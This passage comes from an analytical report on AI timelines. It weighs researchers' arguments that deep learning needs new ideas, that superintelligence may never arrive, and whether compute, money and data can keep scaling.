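Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These are bold predictions for someone with a median forecast of 2040, especially because they involve perception and movement, where Moravec's paradox suggests progress should be slow.

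If both fail, physical skill is lagging even further behind than Erdil thought, and 2040 may be too early for full automation. Success would fit his forecast and Kokotajlo's equally well, though how AI wins the games could still be informative. Patel proposes measuring how fast an AI masters a game it has never seen, because humans are much better at this than current AI. An AI that needed a million practice games would not weaken Erdil's argument about data, but if it learned an unfamiliar game in an afternoon, as a person can, it would be much harder to argue that AI needs decades of data from the world's workplaces.

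## The case that deep learning needs new ideas first

Erdil thinks AI mainly lacks data and computing power. Several other well-known researchers think the problem is how today's networks learn, and that more data and chips won't fix it. Three of them, Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, helped create modern AI, and each has co-founded a company to look for what he thinks is missing. LeCun and Sutton would still use neural networks. Their objections are mostly to what today's networks learn from, and when.

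### Predicting text and predicting the world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a system trained on text learns about the world only secondhand. He told an audience in Seoul in October that language has turned out to be easy for machines but the real world is hard, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). As evidence, he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He grants that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but thinks that most of the real world is much harder to predict than text.

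Training the same kind of network to predict video doesn't solve the problem, in LeCun's view. A video of a street contains a lot of unpredictable detail, such as the movement of each leaf, and a network that must predict every pixel wastes capacity on that detail. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network turns what the system sees now into a list of numbers, and another does the same for what it sees next. A third network predicts the second list from the first. Because the system doesn't have to predict the picture itself, the lists can leave out the leaves and keep an approaching car. If the third network also receives a proposed action as input, the system can compare the likely results of several actions and choose one.

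If the first two networks produce the same numbers for every input, the system predicts perfectly but has learned nothing. Training therefore needs an extra rule that forces the lists to differ between inputs. LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop the idea. Tech Times's *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in May gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target but showed that current models are brittle. In July LeCun was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

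Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the Turing Award for 2024, makes a related complaint. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and have no goal that would make one answer better than another. Patel replied that models trained to solve mathematical problems seem to have the goal of solving them. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but said that the empirical world is different because its consequences have to be learned.

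Sutton's description fits a network that has only been pretrained much better than it fits an agent that has practised writing programs, running them and seeing them fail. That agent has learned from consequences, though only in a small and unusually tidy part of the world. LeCun's concession about programming and mathematics may also matter more than he intends. AI research consists largely of those two things, so a system that is good at them might invent another that can learn to drive, even if it could never learn to drive itself.

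### Whether small errors add up

In talks in 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every step has a probability *e* of going irretrievably wrong, independently of the other steps, the chance that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.001, that chance is about 37% for 1,000 steps and 0.0045% for 10,000, so even a very accurate model would almost never complete a long task.

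The arithmetic is correct, but most errors can be corrected. A model that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, find the fault and rewrite the line. If it corrects 99% of its errors in time, the effective error rate drops to 0.00001 and the chance of completing 10,000 steps rises to about 90%.

Regular tests help even more. A model can divide a job of 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100, test each block, and redo any that fail. Each attempt at a block succeeds about 90% of the time, so finishing all ten takes about eleven attempts on average. If the tests are reliable, the model finishes the job almost every time, with only about 10% more work.

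Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. If each line had carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal, uncorrectable error, the chance of success would have been about 1 in 10²¹⁷.

LeCun's formula still applies to errors that go unnoticed. A compiler rejects a malformed program at once, but no tool flags a bad assumption in a business plan, and a model, like a person, could build on that assumption for weeks. The formula is therefore a good reason to worry about long open-ended tasks, but not to think that writing one token at a time is doomed.

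### What a network can compute, and what training will find

There are also proven limits on what transformers can compute. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. It can do many calculations at once within a layer, but the number of steps that depend on one another can't exceed what the layers allow. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one such pass can compute nothing beyond the reach of a class of simple circuits called TC⁰, which also have a fixed depth however long the input. (The proof assumes that the network does its arithmetic with limited precision.)

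A person given five cups and a long list of instructions for rearranging them can find out where the cups end up by following the list line by line. A transformer can do this in a single pass for short lists, but if TC⁰ circuits are as weak as complexity theorists generally believe, any given transformer will start to fail once the list is long enough.

Writing out intermediate steps removes most of this limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass. The model can write down where the cups are after each instruction, so it only has to handle one instruction at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.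 Hard problems may still need many steps, as they do on any computer.

These theorems are about what a network could compute with the right weights, but training might never find those weights. Suppose a network is trained on long random strings of ones and zeros to predict whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. A transformer can represent that rule. But a guess that gets nearly all of the positions right does no better than a coin toss, so the network's errors give almost no information about how to adjust the weights. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) analyses this kind of failure. If the training examples also show the intermediate results, the problem breaks up into easy steps, and *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a transformer can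 then learn it quickly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has been making a similar point since the 1990s. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gives the example of a network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it outputs 1110. A person would guess that the rule is to copy the number. The network could have represented that rule too, but training produced a different one that fitted the examples equally well. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and rules that apply to any value, and that networks without them will always be unreliable.

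Today's models can get round the problem by writing a program that copies any number and then running it. Marcus regards this as vindication. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, which he published in July 2025, argued that the newest models had improved because they combined networks with symbolic tools such as code. He can fairly claim credit, but if he is right, developers have already added what he said was missing, so its absence is no longer a reason to expect a long wait. His complaint about reliability still applies to work that nobody can reduce to a program.

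### Learning after release

Sutton's main objection is that a language model's weights never change once people start using it, a complaint that would hold even if models reasoned perfectly. He raised it in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he also found it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that has stopped learning.

He and Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, base this on what they call the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is far more complex than any mind, if only because it contains many other minds. Every mind therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. No training set can show in advance what a particular customer wants or how a particular robot's motors will wear out. For the same reason, Sutton calls training on synthetic data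 "a big mistake". One of the hosts objected that the newest self-driving companies had successfully trained their cars largely in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to correct the simulator whenever it differed from real roads, and that an AI should be able to do this itself.

Developers can't just leave training switched on, because of *catastrophic forgetting*. Adjusting the weights to fit a new example damages what they already store. Sutton thinks this is "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly move. He would also keep adding new, randomly initialised units, because ordinary training gradually reduces the network's initial variety. He hopes to have a far better method within a couple of years. Javed said the approach could also work for language models, as long as someone trained a new one from scratch with the new algorithms.

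That makes their programme look more like an extension of deep learning than a rejection of it. Sutton's tone has also changed a little since the 2025 interview, which Patel headlined with Sutton's view that language models are a dead end. He now calls them an amazing scientific breakthrough and "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", but still expects something else to replace them.

Others doubt that all the learning has to happen in a single model's weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton* argues, much as Kokotajlo does, that continual learning can be a property of a whole system. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, Patel treats imitating people and learning from experience as complementary, so a language model could be the starting point for an AI that learns on the job. The coding tool Cursor already updates one of its models from its users' behaviour. Javed replied that this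 takes data from thousands of people, whereas he wants to teach his own copy something that nobody else cares about. For common jobs, pooling users' data looks like a good substitute, and perhaps better than any way humans have of learning. It won't help with jobs that only one person does, which is often the case in original research.

### Learning from less

Sutskever's change of mind is the most striking, because as OpenAI's chief scientist he did much to make scaling the industry's strategy. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now entering another age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). He compared them to a student who practises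 competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100.

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, had already turned this idea into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge and the amount of experience it has had. With enough training data, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense.

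This report defines superintelligence by skill, so a system that needed a thousand times as much practice as a human to learn every profession would still qualify, provided that somebody could supply the practice. Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it matters most where nobody can supply that practice, as in a new field of science or an unprecedented crisis, because a superintelligence has to beat the best humans there too.

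Chollet has also changed his mind. In mid-2024 he said OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into work on language models. That December, he accepted that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, could adapt to tasks it had never seen. In 2025 he told Patel that his estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. He still thinks something is missing, and his company, Ndea, is trying to combine deep learning with a search for short programs that explain a handful of examples.

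Sutskever may have found his missing idea, but outsiders can't tell. In July his company, Safe Superintelligence, announced a partnership with Nvidia that will give it ten times as much computing power. He said in NVIDIA's announcement (2026) that "we have research that is worthy of scaling up", so he evidently still believes in scaling once he has the right thing to scale. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* adds only that the research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works. By July the company had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

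### Extending the paradigm or replacing it

Many people inside the AI companies agree with part of this. Genewein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, report a "relatively broad consensus" that current methods won't reach even human-level AGI as they stand. By AGI they mean only about the level of the median human, so if the consensus is right, scale alone won't produce superintelligence either.

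Genewein and colleagues divide the possible remedies into two kinds. *Evolutions* of the paradigm are additions that many researchers are already working on, such as continual learning, much longer memory and better decision-making in interactive settings. They think some of these will be necessary. *Paradigm shifts* are completely new architectures or training procedures, which will probably come only when the evolutions stop working. Sutton's and LeCun's proposals fall somewhere between the two. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning and internal models of the world among the evolutions, but count pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible shift.

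The distinction matters for estimating arrival dates because forecasters can at least track progress on the evolutions, whereas Genewein and colleagues consider a true paradigm shift nearly impossible to predict.

### How long a new idea takes

Still, suppose that deep learning needs a new idea, and that the idea has the same chance, *p*, of being found in any given year. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. If *p* is 10%, this falls to one-half after 6.6 years.

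Now suppose AI speeds up the search from the third year on, so that each year brings as much progress as two years, or five, would have without it.

| Yearly chance without AI | Speed of search from the third year | Even odds after | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | unchanged | 6.6 years | 65% |
| 10% | twice as fast | 4.3 years | 85% |
| 10% | five times as fast | 2.9 years | 99% |
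| 3% | unchanged | 22.8 years | 26% |
| 3% | five times as fast | 6.2 years | 72% |

With a fivefold speed-up, an idea that would probably have taken more than twenty years takes about six, so even someone who agrees with LeCun about language models could expect superintelligence in the early 2030s. Without a speed-up, early dates require a fairly high chance of a breakthrough each year. Hassabis has suggested that AGI could arrive within five years, after one or two breakthroughs. For even odds of one breakthrough in that time, the chance must be about 13% a year. If two are needed and the second can't begin until the first is complete, it must be about 31%.

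Nobody knows how likely the missing idea is to be found in any given year. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 came about six years apart on average, which would suggest a chance of roughly 15% a year, but the missing idea could easily be harder to find than those were. In November 2025, Sutskever estimated that a system able to learn as well as a human was five to twenty years away.

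After someone finds the new idea, researchers still have to make it work at scale. Javed thinks a new paradigm would perform worse than language models at first, and that the big companies are too tied to their products to accept that drop. He also thinks today's systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions from their own experience, which he considers the source of paradigm shifts. If he is right, AI might speed up ordinary research fivefold but hardly change the chance of finding the new idea in any given year.

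The calculation could also be too pessimistic, since the missing abilities may not depend on a single discovery. Genewein and colleagues note that most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small improvements, and only a few from breakthroughs like the transformer. If continual learning develops the same way, it may arrive gradually rather than suddenly after a long wait.

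## The case that it will never arrive, or that the question is badly posed

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever doubt today's methods but all expect better ones. Other sceptics give no date, for different reasons. Some think no machine, or at least none that learns from data, could match a human mind. Others think AI will keep improving but level off long before it far surpasses humans. Still others think "superintelligence" doesn't name a definite event, so nobody can say when it will happen. Only the first view directly implies that superintelligence will never arrive.

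### What "never" means in a forecast

Taken literally, "never" covers every method anyone might ever invent. Nobody has much evidence about that, so forecasters usually ask about a long but limited period, such as the rest of this century. "Never" then means that superintelligence doesn't exist by 2100, for whatever reason.

Many arguments for "never" support a weaker claim. If deep learning can't produce superintelligence, another method still might. A ban wouldn't make superintelligence impossible either, and it would have to last indefinitely to prevent it. A worldwide ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 13% chance of lasting a century.

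A small chance that superintelligence never arrives doesn't change a forecast's median date much. A 10% chance moves the median from the 50th percentile of the dates forecast on the assumption that it does arrive to the 56th (0.5 ÷ 0.9). A 30% chance moves it to the 71st, which can add decades if the forecast has a long tail. If the chance is above 50%, there is no median date.

### A proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

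The most ambitious argument for impossibility is a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so some program could behave like a human, but they argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer with unlimited perfect data. Each item pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. The engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program below a certain size that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and humans might show ten of them, a random guess is right 1% of the time, so the program only has to do a little better than 1%. The method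 doesn't have to work every time. If *n* is the length of the description of a situation, both the margin over chance and the method's probability of success may shrink as *n* grows, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

Even this is intractable, according to their theorem. No method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with *n*, so situations of realistic complexity would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

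The proof relies on a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. The input is a set of random strings of ones and zeros, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true. Hirahara proved that this task is intractable.

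Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any program clearly beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if none did, there would almost certainly be no perfect predictor. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which nobody can do, so no such method exists.

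Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly.

### What the proof assumes about the data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto identifies a gap in the argument. The engineer's data records human behaviour, but the data in the proof can come from any process that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour has far more structure than such data needs to have. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the data in Hirahara's problem. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

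Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. If we replace human behaviour in the proof with the correct labels for photographs, it follows that no network can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a famous collection of images. Networks have done that since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning whether a picture is dark or light on average.

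One could defend the proof by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper. For instance, they could scramble a message with a cryptographic function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the procedure. No network could learn that function just from seeing messages before and after scrambling. But people write down their intermediate steps, and Guerzhoy points out that including these in the data may make learning much easier, as it does in the odd-or-even problem described earlier. For well-known procedures, the training data may also contain the code.

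A successful repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would probably also have to deal with *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition networks learn quickly partly because their design suits natural images. Children presumably have helpful biases too, since they learn to behave like humans from far less data than the theorem seems to demand.

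Language models are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. They predict what people will write far better than chance, often from hundreds of pages of context. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in "trivially simple situations", but predicting text in a long legal contract is not trivially simple.

The argument still supports a fairly modest conclusion. There is no universal learning method, so deep learning can succeed only where its biases suit the world, and nobody has proved that those biases suit everything humans do. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved the opposite of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that AGI isn't a mathematical certainty.

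Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be about imitating people, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform them. Such a system could learn from proof checkers, simulations and laboratory experiments, none of which require it to reproduce human behaviour. The theorem therefore gives us almost no reason to think that superintelligence will never arrive, and very little reason even to think that deep learning can't produce it.

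### Whether any computer could do it

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the usual arguments by the kind of limit they propose. Surprisingly many are claims that neural networks can't learn something from a feasible amount of data, even when they look like claims about what computers can do at all. But an argument that superintelligence will never arrive has to rule out every kind of computer program, however it is written.

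The physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, to argue that an ordinary computer can't carry out human thought. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They think people and their surroundings are too complex for any model we can build, partly because they are *non-ergodic*, which roughly means that averages from the past needn't hold in the future. They attribute much of AI's apparent progress to flawed tests and to training data that contained the answers.

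But people can't model this unpredictable world accurately either. An AI doesn't have to predict a war or a stock market perfectly to outdo any general or investor. Leaked answers also can't explain new discoveries, since there is no existing answer to leak. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

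Guerzhoy points out that physical processes on Earth produced humans. If no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, then either an almost impossibly unlikely event happened here or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This makes outright impossibility hard to believe, though we can't infer from it how long engineers will need, since evolution took billions of years. These arguments lead to "never" only if the brain does something that no computer can even approximate and that is indispensable for outperforming people. A probability of one or two per cent for "never" seems about right.

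### Growth that levels off

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the idea that an intelligence explosion will then make it orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, has discussed a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18.

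Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because very fast growth seldom lasts. His example is a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

He expects AI to slow down for several reasons.

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would have the same trouble, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.
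- **One slow step can delay everything.** Even if AI writes better software in minutes, somebody still has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate power.
- **Chips are approaching physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
- **More computing brings disappointing gains.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear improvements in performance.

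The evidence against Thorstad's view was fairly thin when he wrote. Chalmers argued that small increases in intelligence lead to large increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and pointed out that Alan Turing helped invent the computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available.

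His point about ideas is probably right, but progress won't necessarily slow. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Total research effort must therefore have grown about 18-fold over those 43 years, or 7% a year. A company that could make copies of its best researcher could increase its effort much faster than that, at least until it ran short of computing power for experiments. Whether progress slows depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and that depends on how much advances in AI speed up AI research.

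The point about disappointing gains depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and at least one now exists. According to Williams, the time horizon of AI on certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is also the sort of evidence Thorstad said was missing. But one such speedup doesn't show that the acceleration will last, since the growth of the world's population also accelerated for a long time before it slowed.

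Thorstad also argues against something much more extreme than superintelligence as defined here. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Building an AI well ahead of the best human in each field might require no more than that. Even if he is right about the intelligence explosion, superintelligence could still arrive gradually in the 2040s.

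His argument supports "never" only if progress levels off before AI gets well past the best humans and no later method restarts it before 2100. His reasons give no grounds for thinking progress would level off at that point. They justify a probability of perhaps 5% for "never", and considerably more doubt about dates before 2030.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Thorstad also asks what it would mean for intelligence to grow a thousandfold. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

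Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is "what the tests test", and mentions a collection of about 70 expert definitions, no two of which fully agree. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also notes that researchers dispute the meanings of "intelligence" and "generality".

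This is a good objection to graphs on which a single line climbs from a mouse to Einstein and beyond. It is a weaker objection to a definition based on tasks, because we can find out whether an AI proves theorems and designs drugs better than the best humans without combining the results into one number. But the definition also requires AI to be *much* better, which is harder to judge in diplomacy than in chess, where players have ratings.

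AI may also become superhuman at different tasks many years apart, in which case people could argue for a decade about whether superintelligence had arrived. Similarly, nobody can name the year Britain became an industrial country, but it plainly wasn't one in 1700 and was one by 1900. This vagueness is a reason to give a wider range of years, but not to put any probability on "never".

### AI as normal technology

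In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object mainly to how people imagine AI, as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use "normal" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how we should treat it. A normal technology can still transform the world, as electricity and the internet did. In a follow-up five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

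Much of their case rests on how slowly inventions spread. Narayanan describes four stages in slides with the same title as the essay. First, someone invents a new method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as code editors. Early users find uses for them, such as making simple apps, and eventually everybody else adapts. A model can do brilliantly on tests even if nobody has built a useful product from it.

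Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but testing a drug on patients takes years. They want to know whether regulators and researchers could shorten that delay.

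Sarma and colleagues distinguish what AI can do from whether people deploy it and how much society then changes. Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on deployment and social change, so someone could agree with them about both and still expect superintelligence by 2030.

But the view is also partly about capability. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test for it regularly, though they disagree with the reasoning behind most forecasts of explosive progress.

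Narayanan explains some of the disagreement in a comment on Anthropic's figures for research automation. He says AI now writes nearly all the code on many software teams, but these teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, whereas many people had expected this level of automation to make output explode and engineers obsolete. He expects other cognitive jobs to change in a similar way, with AI doing the tasks people understand well enough to specify and humans doing the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use the same models may end up with the same ideas.

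Whether this counts against superintelligence depends on why humans are still involved. If AI can't do the work that humans still do, superintelligence hasn't arrived, because that work is cognitive too. If AI could do it but laws, customers or safety rules require a person, superintelligence may already exist. The experience of software teams doesn't show which is more likely, and the AI they use is well short of superintelligence. Narayanan doesn't seem to think full automation of AI research is impossible, since he suggests regulating it.

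*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI normal. That seems right, because the effects would probably start slowly whether or not AI is a normal technology. The normal-technology view is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind laboratory progress by years, perhaps decades. It gives almost no support to the claim that superintelligence will never arrive, and Kapoor and colleagues don't use it to argue that.

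### Which doubts are still reasonable

Williams, who leans towards scepticism himself, has tried to say which kinds of scepticism are still defensible. In his view, responsible sceptics don't dismiss today's AI as fancy autocomplete, deny its obvious abilities, or confidently predict that progress in deep learning is about to stall. They also don't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce, so his standard excludes at least some of the arguments that superintelligence is impossible.

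Skeptics can still doubt how fast and how far AI will go. Self-improvement may be slower than its supporters expect, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual. Williams thinks none of the arguments for these doubts is decisive, and that even the best of them are not arguments against the direction in which AI is heading.

Like Thorstad, he is doubtful partly because he thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a sensible starting point, but it can make people slow to change their minds. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

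The claim that superintelligence will never arrive is also extraordinary, so the same standard applies to it. It requires every method anyone tries to fail for more than seventy years, even though AI has already solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians. Leaving aside bans and catastrophes, all the arguments together justify less than a 10% chance that superintelligence won't exist by 2100. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that progress levels off too soon.

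## Can spending, chips, power and data keep growing?

AI progress could level off if companies run short of the resources behind it. They have improved their models largely by using more computing power and data every year, and Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing, investment and scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Growth at roughly the recent pace looks likely until about 2028. Sustaining it after that would probably take more money than today's economy could spare.

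### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors shrink as its developers make it bigger and train it on more data. It uses the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text. The best-known version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. E is a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and even an ideal model would have some loss. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, with α and β both around 0.3.

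If a company enlarges the model but keeps the same data, only the middle term shrinks. It gets the best results by increasing both together, so with a hundred times as much computation, it should train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text.

The returns diminish quickly. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.05. Ten times the computation then divides that part by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, a cut of about 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the computation.

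These laws have predicted loss very well. Developers can train a series of small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before they pay to train it. The 2022 law also implied that the largest models of the time had too little training data, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, outperformed them. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

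But knowing a model's loss isn't enough to predict which abilities it will have. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, so the one clever step in a proof barely affects it. Errors also compound over long tasks, so small improvements can greatly change what a model can do. Raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of finishing a ten-step task from 11% to 60%. And the formula describes pretraining, but reinforcement learning now uses a large share of the computation, and it trains models to get high scores rather than to make good predictions.

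Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for a law relating computation to a more direct measure of ability. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons on software tasks also grew roughly as a power of training computation. The pattern held over about four orders of magnitude, but they don't consider it decisive because it levelled off somewhat at the top and they tested only two families.

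### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three parts. Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year. Spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Better algorithms make each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. Multiplying these gives growth of 11.25 times a year, which they round down to ten because every factor is uncertain.

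If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, it increases a thousandfold in about 2.9 years. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors continued, the rate would fall to 4.5-fold a year and the same gain would take 4.6 years. A plateau in spending would therefore slow AI progress considerably but not stop it. Existing AI would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

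More recent estimates are broadly similar. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Since 2020, the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year, and the cost of training them by a factor of 3.5.

Some of that growth can't continue, because it came from longer training runs. The length of runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Instead of training for longer than that, a company would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training computation would fall from five times a year to about 3.6 times.

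The fivefold figure may already be out of date. Companies now disclose so little that, as of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4, a model from 2025. Newer models also don't always take more computation to train. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### Money

Spending is still growing fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. For now, the limit seems to be how fast suppliers can build rather than how much the companies are willing to pay.

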